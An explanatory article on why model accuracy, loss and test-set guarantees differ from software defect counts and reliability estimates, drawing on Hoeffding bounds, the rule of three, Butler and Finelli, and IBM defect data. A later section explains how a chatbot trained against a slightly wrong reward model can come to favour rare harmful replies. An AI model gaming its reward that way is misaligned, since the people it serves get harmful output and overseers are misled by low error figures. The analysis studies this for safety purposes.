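# Limits of quantitative error metrics for machine-learning systems compared with conventional software testing

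## What loss, accuracy and software defects each measure

In machine learning, developers make a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of the thing in the photograph. Developers judge models mostly by error metrics, which summarise how often or how far the outputs miss the recorded answers on a set of test cases. In the older tradition of conventional software testing, testers compare a program's behaviour with a statement of what it should do and count the flaws they find. Either kind of number can look good while the system does harm, but for different reasons, which stem from how people obtain the numbers.

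### How a model gets its score

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, a training example consists of an input and a label, which is the answer somebody recorded for that input. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, discusses a model that takes a radiology image and a few facts about the patient and predicts whether the patient has cancer, so each label is a yes or a no.

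Training lowers the model's loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the recorded answers, averaged over the examples. When the output is a quantity, the usual loss is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and answers. If a model predicts remission after 10, 14 and 20 months for three patients, and the true figures are 12, 14 and 14, the squared errors are 4, 0 and 36, and the loss is about 13.3. The six-month error adds nine times as much to the loss as the two-month error.

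When the output is a choice among categories, the model normally gives each category a probability, and the usual loss is cross-entropy. For one example, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Language models train on the same loss, with the next word or piece of a word as the category, so the text itself supplies the labels.

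Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the model's answer matches the recorded one. It is cruder than loss but easier to explain, and it can stay the same while loss changes. On yes-or-no questions, a model that assigns 51% probability to every right answer and one that assigns 99% both have perfect accuracy, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

Accuracy also does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. A false positive is a false alarm, such as a cancer warning for a healthy patient, and a false negative is a missed case. Recall and precision measure these mistakes separately. Recall is the share of actual cancers that the model finds, and precision is the share of its cancer warnings that are correct. Most classifiers return a score and let the user choose the threshold at which it counts as an alarm, so a hospital can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision,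 or the reverse, without retraining the model.

None of these figures means much when measured on the training examples, because a model with enough freedom can memorise them and still be useless on the next patient. Developers therefore measure on a held-out set. Many split it again, into validation data for choosing among versions of the model and test data that, ideally, they use once. The separation has to be strict. Kästner reproduces a demonstration with 200 made-up cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no model can be expected to beat 50% accuracy. If a programmer picks the 25 measurements that best match the labels across all 200 cases before setting some aside for testing, the reported accuracy is 76%.

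What the held-out score is meant to estimate has an exact form. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, write the correctness of a model h as a probability over future data:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

Here D is the mix of inputs that the model will meet, and c(x) is the true answer for input x. Nobody has the future data, so developers compute the average over m test examples instead:

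Ê(h) = (number of test examples with h(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / m

where yᵢ is the recorded label. Statistical theory supplies confidence bounds on the gap between the two, provided that the test examples really come from D. The formula also assumes that the recorded label is the true answer, which a tired radiologist can falsify.

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in the test data and the mix a model receives in use. For example, it occurs from the first day that a hospital uses a cancer model tested on data from different scanners and patients.

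### How a program gets its defect count

Conventional software testing starts from a specification, a statement of what a system must and must not do. Kästner gives the example of a function called next_date. Given a year, month and day, it must return the following day in the Gregorian calendar, or report an error if the input is not a real date. This specification determines the correct output for every possible input, including the billions that nobody will ever test.

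A defect is a flaw that makes the program depart from its specification on some inputs. IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024) calls this a fault and distinguishes it from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour somebody observes in use. Suppose the programmer of next_date treated every fourth year as a leap year and forgot that 1900 and 2100 are exceptions. This single defect causes no failures for decades in a hotel booking system, but in an archive of parish registers it may cause one every time a clerk enters 28 February 1900.

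To find the defect, a tester needs a test oracle, which is anything that decides whether an output is right. William Howden's 1981 survey, quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, lists tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal design descriptions as oracles. A printed calendar will do for next_date, but much other software has no such convenient reference. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge whether the behaviour was correct. This is slow, and it holds back the automation of testing generally.

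The main measure of software defects is defect density, the number of defects found divided by the size of the program, usually in thousands of lines of code. Thirty defects in 60,000 lines give a density of 0.5 per thousand lines. Because the measure counts only the defects found, a team that stops looking for them can report a low density even if many remain. Testing cannot prove that no defects remain, since nobody can run a realistic program on all its inputs.

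A defect count depends on what is treated as one defect. If a faulty leap-year rule is copied into three files, it could be counted as one defect or three. According to the IEEE Computer Society, there is no general theoretical criterion for deciding which fault caused a given failure, because several different changes to the code might each eliminate the failure.

Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, measured how much judgement it takes to count defects. They read 7,401 closed issue reports from five open-source Java projects and used written rules to classify each by the work the developers had done. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as feature requests, gaps in documentation or code cleanup. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective in the raw records had never had a bug. The inspection took 725 hours, and even with the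 rules, two of the researchers disagreed on 340 of the 3,093 reports they had both examined. Some of the classifications are arguable. For example, one report was about large database queries that could have ruinous effects on memory. The researchers classed it as an improvement request because they judged that the program contained no defect, but an administrator whose server had run out of memory might have called it a bug.

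Research on defects is seldom done with such care. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), a review of the field's data sets, found that the standard way to label defects is SZZ, an algorithm that traces bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and that earlier studies had already found problems with its labels. Software engineers also disagree about whether defects are the right thing to count. *Qualities of Quality* (Champion, Khatri and Hill, 2021) examined 75 reviews of research on software quality and found five different ideas of quality, ranging from ease of maintenance to dependability in operation, and widespread doubts about whether the common measures are valid. Even a careful count of defects does not show how many failures to expect in use, because some defects, as the IEEE Computer Society notes, may never cause one. Defect counts are therefore not a gold standard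 for judging a model's error metrics.

One software measure, the failure rate estimated from an operational profile, closely resembles accuracy. The profile is the mix of inputs that a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. If testers draw 10,000 inputs from it and the program fails on three, the estimated failure rate is 0.03%. Like a model's error rate, this figure is an average over sampled cases and depends on the sample. The IEEE Computer Society names deriving the profile as the method's main difficulty and cost. Machine-learning developers often skip that step and treat the data they could get as the profile.

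### Labels and specifications as oracles

A model's score is easier to obtain than a defect count because every labelled example includes the correct output, which serves as the test oracle. The computer runs the model, compares each output with its label, and averages the results. Kästner shows the whole procedure for accuracy in an eight-line Python function. No one has to search for flaws or decide whether two of them are really the same, and all models tested on the same data are scored on the same scale.

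Zhang and colleagues note that companies usually pay outside firms to produce the labels, and that the work can need specialist knowledge. Once the labels exist, though, developers can reuse them to evaluate each new model. That advantage shrinks when there is no single right answer. Kästner observes that if a model summarises emails, people may have to judge the new outputs at every evaluation, which leaves the developer in the same position as a tester without an automatic oracle.

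Labels are convenient, but they cover less than a specification does. Each label answers one question about one input. The next_date specification defines the correct behaviour for 31 February even if no tester has tried that date, whereas a set of labelled chest scans does not define the correct output for a knee scan, or for a child's chest if all the patients were adults. Even for the scans in the set, the label "cancer" omits how urgent the case is, who would suffer from a mistake, and what evidence should support the answer. A score computed from the labels therefore does not measure performance on the missing inputs or account for the omitted information.

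Kästner gives an example of this last omission. Scanners often embed an equipment number in the image, and some models learned to use it to predict cancer because mobile scanners are used for patients too ill to move, who more often have cancer. Predictions based on the equipment number match the labels well. Another model might have learned to recognise tumours and earned the same score, so the held-out set could not be used to distinguish the two. Researchers call this underspecification.

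Averaging also hides differences between groups. A voice assistant that Kästner mentions misidentified 35% more words when the speakers were Black. If a group makes up a small part of the test data, even very poor results for it barely change the overall figure. The labels can be used to score each group separately, but only if someone recorded which group each case belongs to and thought to compare them.

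Giving correct answers is a small part of what software engineers require of a system. Santhanam (2020), in *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems*, compares accuracy with the international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010, and finds that accuracy relates to one of the standard's more than two dozen attributes. Security and reliability, for example, need separate tests.

### Why one wrong prediction is not a defect

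If the function next_date returns the wrong day for a single input, either the test is wrong or the program has a bug, even if the function is correct for 99% of inputs. A team may decide that a bug is not worth the money to fix, but it still counts as a defect.

A cancer model that misreads one scan has not broken a written rule, because developers turn to machine learning when they cannot write a rule for getting from pixels to a diagnosis. Breck, Cai and colleagues, engineers at Google, found it hard to write specific tests because a model's predictions are difficult to specify in advance. Developers expect some errors from the start and ask whether there are few enough for the purpose. The acceptable number varies widely with the use. Kästner suggests that 99% accuracy may be exceptionally good for predicting cancer and terrible for avoiding collisions between aircraft, while 10% could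 be useful in a search for new drugs. These errors have little to do with randomness, since most trained models return the same output every time they get the same input.

The definition of a defect in a machine-learning system is not quite settled. Santhanam concludes that there is "no simple way to define a defect" in such systems, giving the example of a cat that the model takes for a dog, but a few pages later lists the same mistake as evidence of a bug in the model. Zhang and colleagues define a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that puts the system at odds with the required conditions. Under that definition, whether a mistake counts as a bug depends largely on whether anybody has written down a requirement. A model can violate the requirement "The model must find at least 95% of cancers", but it takes many scans to show the violation. The code around the model can also have ordinary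 software defects.

Kästner would rather drop the word "bug" for models and speak of how well they fit a purpose. That seems right, though it can understate the stakes. When a model misses a patient's tumour, it has failed in the full software sense of doing the wrong thing, but there is no defect behind the failure that an engineer could identify and remove.

### Equal scores, unequal harm

Two hypothetical classifiers sort photographs of skin spots into freckles, moles, age spots and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The test set has 10,000 photographs, including 400 of melanomas. Each classifier makes 300 errors.

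| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 300 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Harmless spots confused with each other | 296 | 0 |
| Melanomas taken for harmless spots | 4 | 300 |
| Recall on melanoma | 99% | 25% |

Classifiers A and B have the same accuracy and the same precision on melanoma, since neither labels a harmless spot as melanoma. A's errors are mostly freckles labelled as moles, while B misses melanoma in three out of four patients who have it, leaving them untreated. If a clinic considers a missed melanoma 1,000 times as bad as confusing two kinds of harmless spot, A's errors total 4,296 units of harm and B's total 300,000, about 70 times as many. A developer can train a model with weights like these in the loss, but the labels don't supply the factor of 1,000, so someone has to set it by judging the harm.

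Accuracy can be misleading when the dangerous class is rare. Kästner takes a screening programme in which about 1 patient in 2,000 has cancer. A model that never raises an alarm is right in 99.9% of cases and has no false positives, but it misses every cancer. With 10,000 patients, 5 of whom are ill, it makes 5 errors. A model that finds all 5 but also sends 95 healthy people for a second scan makes 95 errors, so its accuracy is only 99.05%, and anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the model that never raises an alarm.

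The model that never flags a tumour has a recall of zero, which makes its failure obvious. But recall is imprecise here because it is based on only five patients, so one more or one fewer missed tumour changes it by twenty percentage points. To measure recall on 200 cancers by ordinary sampling, the programme would need labels for about 400,000 people.

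## What a test score guarantees in theory

Statisticians can state how far to trust a score from a test set of any size if certain conditions hold, but developers often meet those conditions only in part. The guarantee works well for averages but is much weaker for rare failures, and it no longer holds when the inputs in use differ from those in the test.

### The margin around a score

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits the gap between a model's measured accuracy on m fresh test examples, Ê(h), and its true accuracy on future inputs, E(h):

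Pr[ |Ê(h) − E(h)| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

The left side is the probability that an unlucky sample makes the measured accuracy wrong by t or more. Setting the right side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2m). With 10,000 examples, t is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 0.0136, so the measured accuracy should be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. If a skin classifier scored 97% on 10,000 photographs, its true accuracy should be between 95.6% and 98.4%.

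The margin of error does not depend on the model, so it is the same for a ten-line rule and for a network with a trillion parameters. It also does not grow with the number of future inputs. Halving it takes four times as many test examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that many popular benchmarks have about 10,000 test examples, while thousands of papers a year present improvements of one percentage point or less as important.

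Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative margin because it must hold for every possible error rate. When errors are uncommon, scores vary less from sample to sample. At a true error rate of 3%, the standard deviation of the score on 10,000 examples is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000), or 0.17 percentage points, so a margin of about a third of a point would usually be enough.

Hoeffding's guarantee is harder to apply to loss, because it requires every measurement to lie in a fixed range. For a right-or-wrong score, that range is 0 to 1. If measurements can run from 0 to U, the margin is U times as wide, which follows from the general form of the inequality in R-bloggers' *What is a Good Test Set Size?* (2021). Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so the guarantee does not apply to it unless the developer caps it. A model that gave the recorded answer a probability of one in a billion has a loss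 of 20.7 on that example, and a more confident mistake has a higher loss still.

### Conditions that developers break

The derivation assumes that the test examples are independent draws, but medical images often aren't. If a test uses 20 scans from each of 500 patients, and the model tends to misread all of a patient's scans or none, the 10,000 scans give little more information than 500 independent draws, for which the margin is six points.

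The examples must also come from the same mix of inputs the model will receive in use, and the developer must not have used them to choose the model. Using them to choose widens the margin of error by a limited amount if all the candidates exist before anyone looks at a score. With k candidates and m examples, the margin that holds for all of them at once is √(ln(40k) / 2m). For 10,000 examples, that is 1.8 points with 20 models and 2.3 points with 1,000.

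But developers usually look at a score, change the model and test again, which invalidates this calculation. In the extreme case, a contestant who sees only the score on a test with 10,000 yes-or-no labels can change one answer at a time and watch whether the score rises. About 10,000 submissions reveal every label, and a lookup table of those labels then scores 100% but can't predict new cases. Dive into Deep Learning calls the general problem adaptive overfitting and suggests that the worst-case analyses may be too pessimistic. Researchers can check this only by repeating tests on new data.

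Learning theorists have sought a stronger guarantee that would let a developer trust the training score itself. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis bounded the gap between training error and true error based on the flexibility of a family of models, which they measured as the largest number of data points the family can label in every possible way. Deep networks are so flexible that such guarantees would require perhaps trillions of examples, although thousands are often enough in practice. For now, developers rely on the held-out test, whose guarantee covers only the particular model tested, so they need a new test after retraining.

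### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A margin of error of 1.4 points is adequate for comparing two classifiers of skin spots, but it is too wide for testing a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such case, in which case the developer would record a perfect score.

A perfect score does still carry information. If the model fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the probability of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which so clean a record would have a 5% chance:

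(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators require the same calculation when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations and finds no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in a million. If people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, that bound allows up to 300 failures a day. The actual number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 300 at that confidence level. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million test conversations without a failure. A single failure in the original million would raise the bound to about 4.7 in a million.

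For the same million test cases without an error, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, whose one-sided form allows an error rate of up to 0.12%, or about 122,000 failures a day. Even the rule of three leaves a gap, because the system handles far more cases in use than it did in testing. A bound of 3 in a million could be acceptable for a hospital that reads only 10,000 scans a year.

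### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a control system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. A tester would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would also be weak evidence of the true failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system met the requirement would take 10,000 copies about 340 years of running without a failure.

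The usual requirement for airliners, at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.

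Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models. Testers run the program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again, and the model extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and the fitted curve implied that each further repair would cut it by a factor of about four. At that rate, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But testers can repair a fault only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to cause one. For the other five programs, the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

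Littlewood and Strigini explain why continued testing and debugging brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and testers remove them, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing each one improves the program less. After 40 failures in the testing of a command and control system, the time already spent on testing was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in it is to run the program for a long time again.

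Their own calculation for a program that has never failed starts from an observer who knows nothing about it beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. Applied to the chatbot with its million clean conversations, the formula gives about a 1% chance that the next 100 million uses will pass without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini admit that statisticians can dispute how best to represent ignorance, but they argue that no choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. An observer with good reasons for confidence may start from a stronger belief, but to reach an even chance of a million failure-free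 hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

Testing can support more modest claims. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers a system that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor. If it handles 4,602 demands without a failure, testers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. (At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6.) The claim depends on the oracle being perfect and on each demand being as likely in testing as in operation.

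This discussion arose from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, so the plant's safety case was reworked to allow one failure in 1,000 demands, with a simpler hardware system as a backup. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on the quality of the development process and analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported it only after the reactor was licensed.

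Bishop and colleagues also show that a little remaining doubt can greatly weaken a reliability claim. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands and will say nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case consistent with that opinion, there is a 1% chance that the system fails on every demand. The probability of failure on the next demand is then about 1 in 100, a thousand times the claimed figure.

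### Assuming that failures are independent

Designers of critical systems sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the probability of system failure within an hour is then about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without the assumption of independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

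Experiments have contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this can happen even when teams don't copy each other, because some inputs are harder than others. A failure by one version is therefore a sign that the input is hard and that the next version may fail too. Anyone who uses one model to check another should expect shared failures as well, especially if both learned from similar data.

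Testing does not easily expose the mistake of assuming that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and the tester would be tempted to conclude that the versions were independent and the system about 300 times as reliable as it really was.

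Successive tests of a single program can also depend on each other. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with two parameters, the overall probability of failure and the probability that a failure is followed by another. At one extreme, every test has the same outcome as the one before, so tests after the first add no information. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands then has a probability of nearly 0.9999 of passing all the tests, however many there are.

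In one analysis, sceptical assessors want to show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and they allow a 5% probability that test outcomes are positively correlated. As the system passes more tests without a failure, the lowest confidence they could justify rises for a while, then falls and eventually approaches zero.

A system that fails once in 20,000 demands meets the target, but if the tests were independent, it would almost certainly fail at least once in ten million of them. Ten million tests without a failure therefore start to look more like a sign of faulty testing than of a good system. The tests may all have been easy, or the oracle may have missed the failures. This result is a worst case, because it assumes that the assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the program has no faults. Preliminary results that include this possibility bring the sceptical and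 ordinary estimates much closer together. The possibility is ruled out for a trained model with a known error rate, because the model is already known to fail.

### When a million tests are cheap

Butler and Finelli's calculation was for a program running in real time. When they considered a slow system that took one input a minute and could be tested 1,000 times faster than it operated, the last repair still needed 42 years of testing. They also noted that judging each answer often takes longer than producing it.

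A chatbot is easier to run in bulk. If a simulated conversation takes a minute, 100,000 copies working in parallel can finish 300 million conversations in 50 hours. The number of trials therefore need not limit claims of about one in 100 million, but these claims are still limited by who judges the outputs and where the inputs come from.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same change in conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their work from twenty years earlier. Faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive testing feasible, so doubts about the test oracle and the test equipment mattered more. Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They write that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

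The oracle is a serious difficulty for the chatbot. At two minutes per conversation, reading a million of them would take about 33,000 hours, or some 17 years of work for one person. Developers therefore have to leave most of the reading to a program, usually another model. If the program catches only a share s of the failures, finding none in n conversations gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. With s at 10%, a million conversations with no detected failures would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day. False alarms are easier to handle. If the program wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, people have only 1,000 of the million to check.

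Measuring s requires a set of known failures, and no such set exists for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. In that case s could be zero, so a clean record gives no bound. Similarly, when a trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long.

Tests that are easy to repeat also make it easy to overcount the evidence. Suppose the developer takes 1,000 real requests at random and runs each one 1,000 times, with no failure. That makes a million conversations, but a sample of only 1,000 requests. By the rule of three, the model could still always fail on up to 0.3% of the requests that people make. At 100 million uses a day, that would mean up to 300,000 failures a day, a thousand times the bound from a million separate requests. Measured misbehaviour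 rates for language models can overcount evidence in the same way.

### When the mix of inputs changes

All these calculations assume that the test inputs have the same mix as the real ones. If that is wrong, a larger test does not help.

Suppose a model is right on 99% of test inputs, and all its errors fall in one slice of them, such as photographs taken in poor light, which it always gets wrong. The slice makes up 1% of the test inputs and 30% of the inputs in use:

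| | Share of test inputs | Share of real inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the slice | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| Inputs in the slice | 1% | 30% | 0% |

A model can be 99% accurate in testing and 70% accurate in use without having changed. With 10,000 test examples, the developer would have quoted a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, far smaller than the 29-point drop. Using a hundred times as many examples would narrow that margin without reducing the drop.

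If no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most r times the test error rate. In this example, r is 30 and the test error rate is 1%, so the error rate in use can be at most 30%. It reaches that limit because the only kind of input that became more common contains all the errors. If a kind of input that the model handled well had become more common instead, accuracy would have risen. If a kind of input that appears in use is missing from the test, r has no limit, and the error rate in use could be as high as 100%.

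A developer who knew about the slice and how common it is in use could score it separately and recompute the average using that frequency. With 100 slice examples among the 10,000, the slice's score has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, which is wide but still small enough to detect a serious problem.

Test results for conventional software can also fail to carry over to a new environment. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A program's specification, unlike a set of labels, does at least cover the inputs that the tests missed.

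### When training seeks out the errors

So far the inputs have shifted for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, can shift the inputs towards ones the model gets wrong. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

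The chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to each request. The policy's regret measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy, judged by people's true preferences, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Developers can measure a reward model's error on held-out data, as they can for any other model. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a low error in the reward model ensures that a policy trained on it has low regret.

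Here, the error is the average gap between the predicted and the true reward, as a fraction of the full range of true rewards. The average is over D, the mix of requests and replies in the reward model's data. For a given maximum error ε and regret limit L, D counts as safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. This definition assumes that training finds a policy that is optimal for the reward model.

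If D gives every request and reply some probability, however small, then for any regret limit there is an error low enough to make D safe. A mistake on even the rarest reply raises the average error, so as that average shrinks towards zero, the reward model has to become nearly right everywhere. Eventually it ranks the policies well enough that the one it scores highest is in fact good.

The required error depends on d, the probability in D of the rarest pair of request and reply. At best, an error below roughly d × L / √2 is enough, and Fluri and colleagues prove that nobody can relax their general bound by more than a factor of √2. Suppose the rarest pair has a probability of one in a billion, which is high for replies several sentences long, and the developer will accept a regret L of 0.1. The error must then be below 7 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, it would take about 40 billion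 examples without a mistake just to show that mistakes as large as the full range of rewards are that rare.

The other half of the theorem fixes the error level first. For any level ε above zero, there are realistic mixes of data for which a reward model meets that level and still produces a policy with large regret. A sufficient condition is that some bad policy relies on replies whose total probability in the data is below ε.

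Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and harmful replies in some odd style, with a true reward of 0, make up one in 10,000 examples. In Lukas Fluri's online summary of the paper, the example is a harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji. A reward model that scores these replies just above 1 and is exactly right on everything else has an average error of about 0.0001, and a held-out set of 10,000 examples would contain about one reply that revealed the problem. But the odd replies have the highest score available, so training that maximises the score produces a chatbot that always uses them. The replies that the reward model scores wrongly have grown from 0.01% of cases to 100%, and the chatbot's regret is 1.

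Adding examples of that style fixes only that flaw. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no behaviour with each other, no mix of data is safe, because the probabilities in D add up to 1 and so cannot give every policy's behaviour more than ε. With an allowed error ε of 0.01, a hundred distinct styles of harmful reply are enough to make every mix unsafe.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the language model they started with, which keeps the policy closer to familiar replies. Fluri and colleagues show that the problem can persist despite the penalty if the original model gave some bad replies a low enough probability. They expect this to be common, since a language model has enormously many possible replies and puts most of its probability on a few.

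The theorem concerns the worst case. It proves that such a bad reward model exists, but not that training is likely to find it. Fluri makes this point in the summary, adding that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests and that it remains unclear how far the result explains failures in practice, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions). The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that most chatbots trained this way are harmful, but it does mean that a reward model's low error is not enough to show that a chatbot is harmless.

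Developers can instead test the finished chatbot. Its policy is fixed once training stops, so Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three apply to it as they would to any other model, given fresh requests from real use and someone to judge the replies. The reward model is a poor judge because it would score highly the same bad replies that it wrongly rewarded during training.

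## Studies of defect counts, code coverage and reliability in conventional software

Since the late 1960s, software engineers have judged program quality by defects per thousand lines of code. They later added measures of a program's complexity and of how much of its code the tests run. These measures have been used for longer than test scores for machine-learning models, but they often predict failures in use poorly, and a defect count is in one respect worse than a model's accuracy.

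### A few defects cause most failures

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of the problems that customers had with nine of the company's large software products. He estimated how long a single installation would run, on average, between failures caused by any one defect. Averaged over the nine products, the results were:

| Time between failures from one defect | Share of defects | Share of failures |
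|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 16 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 19 months | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column gives the relative number of failures each group causes, which is the group's share of the defects divided by its time between failures.

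Suppose a product has 1,000 defects in these proportions. Removing the 14 that cause failures most often would cut the number of failures by 54%. Removing the 616 that cause them least often would cut it by only about 3%, even though far fewer defects would remain. An often-quoted figure for nine large IBM products is more extreme: about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. Downtime measures hours lost instead of the number of failures, so the two figures need not agree.

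A defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years at one installation will cause about one failure a year if 5,000 customers run the product. Adams asked whether the vendor should send the repair for such a defect to all of them, since repairs sometimes introduce new errors and most customers would never encounter the original defect. He concluded that preventive repair was worthwhile mainly for the few defects that cause frequent failures, which customers find early in a product's life. For most defects found later, he concluded that a typical customer was better off installing the fix only after experiencing a problem.

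*Software reliability*, which reports an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs, also found that failure rates varied widely between individual errors. It concluded that this variation invalidated many of the reliability models then in use.

A model's error rate avoids this problem because it weights each kind of mistake by how often it occurs in the test sample. This makes it a better measure than a defect count in that respect, provided that the sample resembles real use. Neither measure accounts for harm, though. A defect in a radiotherapy machine that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use may matter more than a misaligned menu that annoys users every day. An attacker who learns of a rare defect can also trigger it at will.

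### Defects found depend on the search

*Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) tested several common beliefs against data from two releases of a major commercial system that ran telephone exchanges. One was the belief, often held by managers, that the parts of a program with the most defects in testing will also give customers the most trouble. The sample from one release had 140 modules (separately maintained parts of the program) and 1,669 recorded faults, and the sample from the other had 246 modules and 3,646 faults.

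*A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) reports that most of the faults found before release, 93% in one release and 77% in the other, were in modules that had no faults afterwards. The faults found after release were concentrated in other modules, and 10% of the modules contained all of these faults in the first release and 80% of these faults in the second. *Software Metrics and Risk* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes the worst modules after release as the ones that had shown no faults before it.

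Their explanation is that testers had examined some modules much more thoroughly than others. Suppose modules A and B each start with 40 defects. Testers spend a month on A and find 36, then spend an afternoon on B and find 4. The count before release makes A look nine times as bad as B, but A is released with 4 defects and B with 36. The count after release also depends on how much each module is used, since a module that no customer runs will show no faults however many it contains. *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026) says that users select the code that runs and provide the input that triggers the mistakes.

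Fenton and Ohlsson had no records of testing effort, so this explanation was a conjecture. A study by Wu and colleagues, described by Galinac Grbac and colleagues, gives it some support. In one project, the 38.4% of modules that had looked sound in testing contained 94.4% of the faults found in the field. The pattern did not recur in the next project, although the same developers used the same languages and tools. Wu and colleagues investigated the difference and attributed it to how much effort each project had put into reviews and testing.

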